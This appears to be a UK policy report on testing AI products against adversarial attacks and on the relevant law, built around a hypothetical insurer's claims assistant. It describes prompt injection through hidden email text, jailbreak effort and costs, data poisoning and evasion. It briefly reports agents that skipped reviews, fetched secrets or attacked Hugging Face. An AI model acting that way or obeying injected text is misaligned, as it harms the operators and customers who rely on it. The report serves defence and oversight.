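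The same reasoning shows how much a tester can conclude when every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 attempts all failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. After n failures with no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
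|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if all 300 test attacks fail, the true success rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, an insurer that expects 1,000 attacks a year would have a 63% chance of at least one succeeding. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failing, which is probably too many for two people in two weeks but manageable for a program. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps testing a language model where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

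Small improvements are also hard to confirm. In the invented test, wrongful payments fell from six to two after the fix. If the fix had done nothing, chance would produce a fall at least that large about one time in seven. The vendor may well have fixed the fault, but the insurer would need to run more attempts to be confident.

This arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A tester who tries 30 versions of each of ten ideas may learn little more from the 300 attempts than from ten, and ten failed attempts only put the upper limit at 26%.

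Some scenarios also seem much easier to attack than others. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attack attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success within 20. The measured figure was only 78.6% after 200, probably because attacks almost never worked in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Buyers should therefore ask for results by scenario, since a low average can hide one attack that nearly always works.

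The formula underestimates the risk from repeated attempts when attackers learn from them. Suppose an attacker refines the wording, so that the success rate is 1% for the first 50 attempts and 5% for the next 50. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 95%, compared with 63% if the rate had stayed at 1%. If the attacker publishes wording that works, others can copy it and may succeed on their first attempt.

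The upper limit also applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried. In the invented test, 300 published attacks failed, which suggested a success rate of at most 1%, but the adaptive attacks then succeeded 2% of the time.

### How AISI tests safeguards

AISI tests the safeguards that leading AI companies use to stop people getting harmful information or actions from a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a five-step process for developers:

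1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the attackers and assumptions in mind.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out of the system and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

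The process requires the developer to commit to a claim that others can check, though it doesn't set a pass mark. For the insurer's assistant, the requirement set in the first step might be that a claims handler can't get it to draft a threatening letter within an hour of trying.

That requirement, like AISI's later work on safeguards, is based on the effort an attack takes. The attack success rate matters less for jailbreaks, because someone who finds one that works can often reuse it. In AISI's example for developers, testers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A risk model then estimates how far that effort would deter people from misusing the AI, and the developer can compare the result with a limit it chose in advance. The estimate of deterrence is probably the weakest part, because it is hard to measure how many people give up after, for example, an hour.

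AISI got past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, had risen from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI researcher Davies said that for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

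The improvement is uneven. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that attacks need to be longer only against the models with the strongest safeguards, and only for some kinds of request. Davies reports that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. A threatening letter about an insurance claim is probably closer to the second category. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break.

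A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and attributes improvements in resistance to developers' investment in safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI later reported consistent results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes attacks on four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. A more expensive attack might still have worked, so this doesn't contradict AISI's finding that every system could fail.

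These figures help the vendor choose which language model to rent, but they only measure jailbreaks. The insurer is more worried about hidden text in repair estimates, and the vendor would need to test its own product for that.

### Who checks the testers?

Buyers had no recognised way to tell whether a security firm knew how to test AI until CREST launched its Security Testing of AI standard on 25 August 2026. Tarre reports that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, its staff's competence, its methods and tools, its quality controls, how it identifies AI-specific risks, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Non-members can apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, but every applicant must hold CREST's accreditation for ordinary penetration testing or apply for it at the same time.

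A buyer could easily confuse this standard with the one CREST introduced a month earlier, in July, which accredits firms for using AI responsibly in their own penetration tests (Simpson, 2026). A firm could qualify for the July standard without having attacked a language model. Simpson described the later standard as technology-agnostic, but the launch reports present it as being for testing generative AI and products built on language models. An insurer that wants its damage grader or fraud score tested should therefore also ask for examples of work on predictive models.

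The UK government wants a larger market for third-party AI assurance, which means independent checks on whether an AI system is trustworthy. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to raise the quality of these checks: certifying or registering the people who do them, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. The government chose to start with people because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two. The roadmap doesn't cover the certification of AI products.

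The roadmap's case against certifying methods now is reasonable, because best practice is still changing and a certificate might suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certification can also be slow. It takes six months to a year on average under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, and the insurer's vendor would have retrained its fraud model at least twice by then. But even a registered professional can run a weak test if the supplier won't reveal how its defences work. The roadmap identifies poor access to information as a barrier and includes a plan to map what assurance firms need to see. This mapping may do more for adaptive testing than a professional title would.

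The government launched a consortium in June 2026 to do this work. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium will also write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The roadmap promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls the centre a central pillar of that fund. If the centre's money comes out of the £11 million, only £0.5 million is left for anyone else.

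### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Certification bodies audit companies against the standard, and UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, checks that those bodies are competent and impartial. BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first body UKAS had accredited to do these audits. UKAS had reported in September that seven bodies were close to completing accreditation and 12 more were applying.

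The insurer can expect a claims vendor with a certificate to have policies on AI, named people responsible for them and a process for dealing with risks, which makes it more likely that someone will act on a bad test result. But UKAS checks BSI, and BSI checks the vendor's management, so a certificate could be valid even if no outsider had ever attacked the vendor's models. Two vendors could hold the same certificate even if hidden-text attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against one product and 20% against the other.

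| Evidence from the vendor | What an outsider checked | What the insurer should still ask |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages AI | Does it cover the team that builds this product? |
| Report from a CREST-accredited firm | The product, on certain dates | Which attacks did the firm try, and with what access? |
| The vendor's own test results | Perhaps nothing | Can an outsider repeat the test? |

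A test report is the most useful of the three, but it goes out of date as soon as the vendor changes the product or an attacker thinks of a new attack.

### Logs and signs of probing

David C advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean keeping everything the language model reads and writes as well as every tool call. The insurer's logs should also record which version of the model, instructions and filters was running, or its engineers may not be able to reproduce an attack. Because the logs will contain customers' data, only a few people should have access. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the logs, since an attacker who controlled it could remove the evidence. Staff also need to be careful about asking another AI agent to summarise the logs, because they will include any instructions hidden in the original emails.

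Some failed tool calls are more suspicious than others. The assistant has no legitimate reason to call the payment tool while it reads a stranger's email, so a single attempt justifies an alert. Failed policy searches are more common because customers often mistype their policy numbers. If the insurer normally sees 20 failed searches a day, and they are independent, an alert set at 35 a day would be triggered by chance only about once every two years. A patient attacker could still stay below that threshold.

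Companies have to decide how often to check for these signs. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" in guidance on the Code as anything from continuously to weekly for high risks, and quarterly or annually for lower ones. The insurer might send payment alerts immediately to the person on duty and review the damage grader's results every week.

### Telling drift from an attack

A model can become less accurate without any attack because the world has changed since it was trained, which is called drift. New cars have different bumpers, phones process photographs differently, and repair prices rise. The insurer can look for drift by comparing recent inputs and scores with those from a period when it knew the model was working well.

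Suppose the share of photographs that the grader marks as write-offs rises from 4% to 6% in a month. If a hailstorm caused the rise, the extra write-offs should come from one region and from many unconnected customers. If they nearly all come through two garages, fraud is more likely. A change that affects every customer with the same new phone suggests a technical problem. The random vehicle inspections also help, because scores alone can't show whether the model is right.

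Drift can also make an attack harder to notice. If fraud scores normally vary by 10% from month to month, a fraud ring that shifts them by 3% won't stand out in the total, though it may when scores are compared between repairers.

### Reports from outsiders

Customers and researchers may find weaknesses that the insurer's own tests missed. Through a vulnerability disclosure process, the insurer tells them where to report these, what testing it permits and how soon it will reply. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC published joint work on how far this practice, long established for ordinary software, can help address ways of bypassing AI safeguards.

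An AI weakness may not appear on every attempt. Suppose a researcher reports hidden text that works on 5% of attempts. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing and might close the report as mistaken. The engineer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Reports should therefore include the exact text, the date and the number of attempts, and the company should match each report to the version running at the time.

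Whoever receives a report of a weakness often can't fix it. If the weakness is in the language model, the insurer has to pass the report to the vendor, which passes it to the AI company. A fix may take months, and other products that use the same model may have the same weakness. In the meantime, the insurer can restrict what the assistant does, for example by sending small claims back to human handlers. Researchers also need to know when they may publish, since anyone could then copy the attack.

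Some companies pay people who report jailbreaks. AISI suggests this kind of bounty programme as one way to keep measuring risk after release. If researchers who once needed a week to find a jailbreak now need an afternoon, the developer knows that its safeguards have weakened and can respond before criminals exploit the weakness.

### Restoring a known good state

After an attack, the insurer will want to go back to a version of the product it trusts. It can do this only if the vendor has kept copies of everything that affects the assistant's behaviour, including its models, instructions, filters, tool permissions and stored memory. The vendor should practise restoring these copies, because an untested backup may not work.

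Restoring the software doesn't undo what the attack did. Any hidden instructions the assistant saved in a claim summary will still be there. The insurer has to find the first sign of the attack in its logs, then check every summary, draft and payment the assistant produced after that. If the logs label text by its source, staff can start with the files that contain text from the attacker.

The old version may also have the weakness that let the attacker in. If so, the vendor has to fix the fault, or remove the tool the attacker used, before putting the assistant back into service. It would be sensible to restart with a handler approving every payment and relax this once a new round of attacks has failed.

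Poisoned training data can take longer to clean up. Suppose that in October the insurer discovers that a fraud ring's claims entered the training data in January. The January, April and July models were all trained on those claims, so the last clean model is from the previous October. It is a year out of date and may miss newer kinds of fraud. The vendor could run that model while removing the ring's claims and retraining, and handlers could review more claims than usual. Any of the ring's claims that the insurer fails to identify will remain in the new model's training data.

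### When the supplier changes its model

After testing every part of its assistant, the insurer may find that the AI company has replaced the language model. Instructions that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one. The Code only recommends treating a major update as a new model for testing, so the vendor should seek stronger contract terms, such as a fixed model version, notice of changes and enough time to test a replacement.

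Rerunning past attacks is a useful start, but it can make a new model look safer than it is. Testers refined those attacks against the old model, so they may fail on the replacement only because it responds to different wording. If 6 of 300 attacks succeed against the old model and none succeed against the new one, the new model may be safer, or the testers may not yet have found its weaknesses. They need to search for new attacks, with the same time and access as before. They should also repeat the honest emails and check that handlers still get useful drafts.

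The vendor can then introduce the new model gradually. It might run both models on the same emails for a week, with only the old one able to use tools, and have someone review the cases where they choose different actions. After that, it could give the new model 5% of the work. The old model must remain available throughout, which is another reason to agree the dates with the AI company.

The insurer may also need to retest even if its supplier has changed nothing. AISI lists newly discovered ways round safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users can get from a model. If researchers publish an attack that works on products like the insurer's, earlier test results may no longer apply.

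The AI company makes some changes to the model without notice. To detect them, the vendor can send the model the same 40 test emails every morning and compare the actions it chooses with those it chose the day before. If one or two choices usually change but 15 change overnight, the AI company has probably altered something, and the vendor can suspend automatic payments until it finds out what.

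## What do the law and industry regulators add?

The law adds penalties but little detail about attacks. The main UK laws that apply to AI products don't mention poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. They impose broader duties, such as keeping personal data secure or making a medical device safe, and a company may breach these duties if it leaves its product open to attack. The EU's AI Act names the attacks, but its requirement to resist them starts in December 2027 at the earliest and probably won't cover the hypothetical insurer's claims product.

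### The duty to protect personal data

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, applies to nearly every company that handles information about people. Article 32 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep that information secure, and regular tests of whether the measures work. What is appropriate depends on the risk to people, the cost of the measures and the state of the art. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the law's security principle.

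Because the duty refers to the state of the art, it can become stricter without a new Act of Parliament. Loading only the weights from a model file costs almost nothing, so a vendor that lost customers' data by opening an untrusted pickle file would struggle to defend itself. It would be harder to argue that the law requires differential privacy for every model, because it can make a model less accurate.

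The duty applies to the insurer, and to the vendor if it handles customers' data on the insurer's behalf. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, an NHS software supplier, £3.07 million after attackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication. That was an ordinary break-in, but it shows the ICO will fine suppliers as well as the organisations that hire them.

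Article 32 protects personal data, so it covers only some attacks on the insurer's product. If hidden text makes the assistant email one customer's details to another, the insurer has a personal data breach. It must report this to the ICO within 72 hours of finding out, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Membership inference probably counts too if it reveals that a named person's claim was in the fraud data. Poisoning is less clear, though a corrupted model that gave honest customers high fraud scores would at least raise questions about the accuracy of their data. A doctored photograph that earns someone an extra £500 exposes nobody's information, so the insurer could probably leave its damage grader undefended against such photographs without breaking data protection law.

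The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* is more specific than the law. It describes membership inference and model inversion, and advises companies to avoid overfitting, consider how much confidence information users need, and monitor queries. It also warns that some models contain personal data by design. For example, a k-nearest-neighbours model classifies a new case by comparing it with stored past cases, so anyone who receives the model also receives those records. The guidance mentions adversarial examples too, but its main concern is leaks of personal data. A company can choose other measures, but it would have to explain why they were adequate if the ICO investigated.

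On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents that sets out its current expectations, as Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports. It warns that "malicious instructions" could spread across connected systems, which comes close to naming prompt injection. It expects companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and support that choice with guardrails, permissions and approval thresholds. It also suggests registering an owner and a set purpose for each agent. These are much the same controls as the NCSC recommends, but a company that ignored them and then lost personal data could face a fine.

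The responses will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Courts must take a statutory code into account where relevant, so a passage on prompt injection or model inversion would carry more weight in the code than in ordinary guidance.

### Does the cyber resilience Bill cover AI suppliers?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will amend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services and some digital companies to manage risks to their computer systems. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming". Even after it passes, many of its main reforms will need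 secondary legislation to take effect, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* points out.

Developing or selling AI doesn't by itself bring a company under the Bill. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists the kinds of organisation it covers, and an AI supplier could belong to several of them:

- A cloud computing service is already covered by the 2018 Regulations. If the claims vendor runs its product for customers online and isn't a small firm, it may count as one.
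- A managed service provider looks after other organisations' IT systems. The Bill adds medium and large providers, with the ICO as their regulator.
- A data centre comes into scope at 1 megawatt of capacity, or at 10 megawatts if it serves only its owner. This would cover many buildings that run AI models, but a secure building can still house a model that obeys hidden text.
- A critical supplier is one that a regulator has designated because disruption to its services could seriously affect the economy or daily life. An AI company whose model supported several hospitals or power companies might qualify.

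The test for critical suppliers is about disruption, so it suits an attack that takes a service offline better than a backdoor or a poisoned model, which may never stop the service from running.

The Bill would require companies in scope to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would raise the penalties. Technology providers would also have to tell their customers about significant incidents. This could help the insurer, which otherwise relies on its contract with the vendor to learn of an attack on the product. Unless the AI company is also in scope, it may still have no legal duty to tell the vendor.

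### The clause on AI agents

The Bill had no provision for AI agents when it was introduced in November 2025. The government came under pressure to add one after agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the model library Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses and learn from AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

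A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and consultation are to follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The two readings are compatible if ministers can demand information from foreign companies but only after such an incident. The secondary legislation will probably settle this. On either reading,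 the clause lets the government investigate AI products but doesn't require them to resist attacks.

Miller, whose company HelmGuard sells AI security, thinks the clause is too weak. HelmGuard found its own agents skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved software, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident, and the Bill would not require a company to report such a near miss. Miller has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the point also applies to ordinary attacks, because an insurer loses no money when a payment call is blocked, yet the call can still be a sign of an attack.

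It isn't clear whether a successful prompt injection would count as a loss of control. An assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email is arguably under the stranger's control, but its operator can still switch it off. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

The government rejected a separate proposal from Lord Clement-Jones for an emergency power to shut AI down. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government's reason was that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and blocking a model at home wouldn't stop people building or misusing it abroad. That is a fair objection to a national switch, but it doesn't apply to an emergency stop for one company's agent, which the NCSC already recommends and the insurer could operate itself.

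### Five industries compared

Industry rules vary more in legal force than in what they require on adversarial attacks. Almost all of them rely on a general duty.

| Industry | Instrument | Legal force | What it says on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Model risk management principles (SS1/23) | Supervisory expectations for certain banks | Calls for independent validation, with no set test for crafted inputs |
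| Finance | Operational resilience rules | Binding on banks, insurers and some others | Covers severe disruption from any cause |
| Finance | Critical third parties regime | Binding on designated suppliers | Covers the resilience of systemic services |
| Health | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | General duties on safety and performance |
| Health | The AI Airlock | Voluntary trial programme | Adds no duties |
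| Vehicles | UN Regulation 155 | Binding where national approval rules require it | Lists cyber threats, mostly to software, data and communications |
| Vehicles | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding, though not yet fully in operation | General standard of safe driving |
| Energy | NIS Regulations 2018 | Binding on operators of essential services | General duty to manage cyber risk |
| Energy | Ofgem's AI guidance | Voluntary | Treats cyber security as one of several risks |
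| Defence | JSP 936 | Binding within the Ministry of Defence; reaches suppliers through contracts | Systems must be robust and secure |

### Finance

A bank might use a model to block suspicious card payments. Criminals with stolen card details could attempt an evasion attack by making small purchases, seeing which ones go through, and adjusting the amount, the shop and the time of day.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, set out its model risk management principles in SS1/23. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks should keep an inventory of models, rank them by risk and have people independent of the developers validate them. Validators might test a bank's fraud detector on last year's payments and find that it catches 90% of the fraud.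 That result doesn't measure how well the detector catches criminals who have since learned which payments get through. Validators could add an adaptive attack to the tests, but SS1/23 doesn't specify one.

SS1/23 doesn't apply to insurers, but the motor insurer must follow the operational resilience rules of the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It must identify its important business services, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, and show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. If the insurer sets a limit of two days for paying claims, it needs enough trained handlers to meet that limit with the assistant switched off. The rules therefore legally require some of the preparation for an emergency stop. They do much less about an attack that sends some of the money to a fraudster while claims are still being paid.

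Many financial firms rely on the same few technology suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, and the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England then jointly oversee its most important services to the financial sector. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the Treasury designated four global cloud and technology providers in July 2026 and five more suppliers later in the year. Oversight is limited to those most important services, so it does not necessarily cover every AI model that a designated cloud provider sells.

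Designation doesn't relieve the customer of responsibility either. The FCA said on 24 November that regulated firms must still meet their own obligations when they rely on a third party's agent, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). If the rented language model causes the insurer to mishandle claims, the insurer must still answer to the FCA for it.

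An update can also change which rules apply. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that explains household spending and later starts recommending credit products. Its provider may then need FCA authorisation. Legal 500 advises businesses to agree in the contract who can approve new functions. For the insurer, such a term could stop the vendor from using a routine update to give the assistant power to change bank details.

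The regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance about preparing for and recovering from cyber incidents. The number of incidents reported to the FCA in October 2026 was the second-highest monthly total in five years. Alongside the guidance, the regulators are publishing "effective practices" on AI, which include dealing with weaknesses that attackers could exploit using AI. These practices will help a bank whose ordinary software is under attack from an AI system, but a bank well prepared for that could still be badly prepared for an attack on its own fraud model.

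### Health

Suppose a hospital uses software to examine chest X-rays and move the most urgent to the top of the queue. An attacker who has broken into the hospital's image store makes small changes to some of the files, so that the software ranks seriously ill patients as routine. The attacker then demands money to reveal which files they changed.

Software intended for diagnosis is normally a medical device. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, its manufacturer must show that it is safe and performs as intended, and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Regulations don't mention adversarial inputs, but the MHRA could reasonably question a risk analysis that ignored image tampering, since a delayed diagnosis can kill a patient whether an attack or a fault caused the delay.

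The evidence for medical imaging software usually comes from clinical studies on genuine images. A study of 5,000 unaltered X-rays can show how often the software misses a collapsed lung, but not how it responds to an altered file. The hospital could use hashes or digital signatures to detect changes to stored images, which would cost less than having the manufacturer train a model to withstand them.

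The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products. Its pilot began in 2024 and examined questions such as how to deal with invented outputs, explain a model's results and monitor the model in hospitals. That work could lead to better rules, and monitoring may reveal some attacks. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and hospitals shouldn't treat it as evidence that a product has passed a security test.

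### Vehicles

A self-driving car reads road signs with a camera, so an attacker can mislead it by changing a sign, without hacking the car. In 2020 researchers at the security firm McAfee stuck a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in an older Tesla read it as 85 mph.

UN Regulation 155 requires a car manufacturer to have a system for managing cyber security throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from its suppliers. An approval authority checks that system before approving a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year. Most of the threats and countermeasures in the Regulation's annex concern communications, software updates and data. Road signs altered with tape, as in the McAfee test, don't fit well into any of these categories. But manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, and after that test it would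 be hard to argue that altered signs aren't one. The EU has required compliance for all new vehicles since July 2024, so a British manufacturer that exports there has to follow the Regulation.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Although the Act doesn't mention machine-learning attacks, its comparison with human drivers is useful for judging them. A careful driver would notice tape on a speed limit sign, or at least doubt an 85 mph limit on a suburban street, so a car that sped up would fall short. The car would not fall short if someone had replaced the sign with a perfect forgery that also fooled people.

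The law also applies to attackers. Under section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, it is an offence to interfere with a traffic sign where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The 2024 Act adds a more serious offence if an automated vehicle then kills or injures someone. Researchers would not commit these offences by developing a new kind of sticker in a laboratory, but they might by testing it on a public road.

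### Energy and defence

An energy company might use a model to schedule the charging of thousands of electric cars for when power is cheap. An attacker who controls some of the chargers could send false readings that make the model expect low demand, and it might then start too many cars charging at once. Mondaq reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of consumer appliances, which is about 43,000 home chargers at 7 kilowatts each. Such a company would become an operator of an essential service and would have to manage the cyber risks to its systems, which should include false readings from chargers.

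A smaller company would have only guidance to follow. The energy regulator Ofgem published its guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025. It covers governance, risk and staff skills as well as cyber security, but creates no new duties. A company with 20,000 chargers could therefore run an untested model under that guidance, even though an attack on several companies of that size could strain the grid as much as an attack on one large company.

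In defence, the attacker may be a foreign state with its own AI laboratories. If a drone uses an image model to recognise armoured vehicles, the enemy can set out cheap decoys or paint its vehicles with patterns that make the model misidentify them. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, governs how the armed forces develop and use AI. It implements the ministry's AI principles, one of which requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Suppliers must comply with the directive if it is a term of their contract.

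The word "demonstrably" should matter in practice, because the ministry is a single buyer with its own testers and can refuse to pay for a system that fails. The insurer's vendor has no such customer. But the ministry can't test against camouflage that an enemy hasn't yet revealed, and other industries will learn little from its evidence because much of it has to stay secret.

### Selling into the EU

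The EU's AI Act applies to British companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to help prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

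Unlike provision 2.2 of the Code, the Act lists which attacks a developer should consider. But it is just as vague about how well a system must withstand them. The phrase "where appropriate" gives developers much discretion, and under Article 15 the European Commission is meant to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail.

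The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules would apply to the products discussed above as follows.

| Product | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Motor insurer's claims product | Probably not: the list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance | – |
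| Bank's card-fraud detector | Probably not, though a credit-scoring model would be | – |
| X-ray triage software | Yes, if medical device rules require an outside assessment | August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Separate vehicle approval rules apply | – |
| Controller for car chargers | Yes, if it is a safety component of the electricity supply | December 2027 |
| Military drone | No, the Act excludes military uses | – |

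Only two of the six would have to meet Article 15, and each only under certain conditions, because the EU chose its list to protect people's safety and rights rather than companies' money. A vendor can therefore sell an easily fooled damage grader in the EU as well as in the UK.

The AI company behind the insurer's assistant has separate duties if the EU considers its model capable of systemic risk. TechRadar notes that Article 55 requires the company to keep assessing and reducing those risks, secure the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The Article also requires adversarial testing. British customers may benefit from this work, since the company will probably sell the same model in the UK and the EU, but they have no right to see the results.

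Part of the AI Act also applies in Northern Ireland under its post-Brexit arrangements. It covers AI closely integrated into a physical product on the market there, such as a medical device or a smart speaker. Society for Computers & Law reports that the first rules applied from 10 November 2026 and that the main high-risk rules for products follow in August 2028. Chatbots and most business software are not covered, so the claims product wouldn't need a separate version for Northern Ireland.

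The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may affect the insurer's vendor sooner. It covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network, including phone apps and any remote processing they need to function. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it generally excludes standalone online services, as well as medical devices, which have their own rules. If the vendor published an app in the EU for photographing damaged cars, the Act would probably cover the app and the image model behind it.

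Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available (Mondaq, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*). The Act's main product requirements apply from December 2027.

These deadlines suit ordinary software, where engineers can usually identify a weakness and tell when they have fixed it. If customers discover that photographs taken at dusk earn higher payments and start taking them then, they are exploiting a flaw in the image model, but they are only using the app as intended. The vendor would also struggle to say when a fix became available, since retraining might only reduce the error rate from 30% to 8%. A cautious vendor would report edited or specially crafted images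 and ask its lawyers about other cases.

### Should the UK have a single AI law?

Some people who call for "a single law" want one Act that covers AI in every industry, while others want one regulator, or legal duties for the companies that build the most powerful models. During the Bill's passage, Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend bringing new sectors under cyber regulation as threats emerged. Lord Holmes supported him and had earlier proposed a single regulator for AI. Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes these proposals and reports that the government has rejected the single-regulator model.

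The main argument for a single law is that the existing rules leave gaps. Lord Birt complained that the Bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors and leaves out much of the economy. None of the rules described above requires the insurer's damage grader to resist doctored photographs, and the duties that apply to its language model depend on whether an attack exposes personal data or interrupts a service. A law that applied to the developer would also deal with a weakness at its source. If one language model supports 500 products, the developer can test it once, whereas 500 vendors would each have to repeat the test with less access and expertise.

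Overlapping reporting requirements are also a problem. An attack that made the insurer's assistant leak customers' records could involve the ICO, the FCA and the PRA, each with its own form and deadline. One regulator could take a single report and pass it to the others.

Supporters of the current approach reply that harm depends on the product. A model that misreads one photograph in a hundred might be good enough to estimate the cost of a dented door but far too unreliable to drive a car. The MHRA understands the consequences of a missed diagnosis, which a general AI regulator would have to learn or ask the MHRA about. Existing regulators can also act at once. By 24 November, soon after Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority had persuaded the company to change its consumer terms, and the ICO had agreed a monitoring arrangement with it. But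 the ICO arrangement is voluntary, and neither agreement shows that Muse can withstand a hostile email.

The EU's experience supports arguments both for and against a UK law. The EU named the main attacks in law in 2024, which no UK statute has done. But two years later it postponed the duties because the standards companies needed weren't ready. A UK law passed now would face the same problem.

That is a good argument against a general Act with a duty to "withstand" attacks, but a weaker one against a narrow duty on developers to test their models, publish the results and tell customers about newly discovered weaknesses. Developers could do all of this without an agreed pass mark, and some of the largest already publish results voluntarily. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

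A developer might respond to legal duties by withholding its best model from the UK or by publishing only flattering tests. The risk of withholding seems modest when the duties resemble those the developer already has in the EU. Selective publication is a more serious concern, so a law would need to give an independent body, such as the AI Security Institute, the right to run its own tests.

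## How far do companies follow the guidance?

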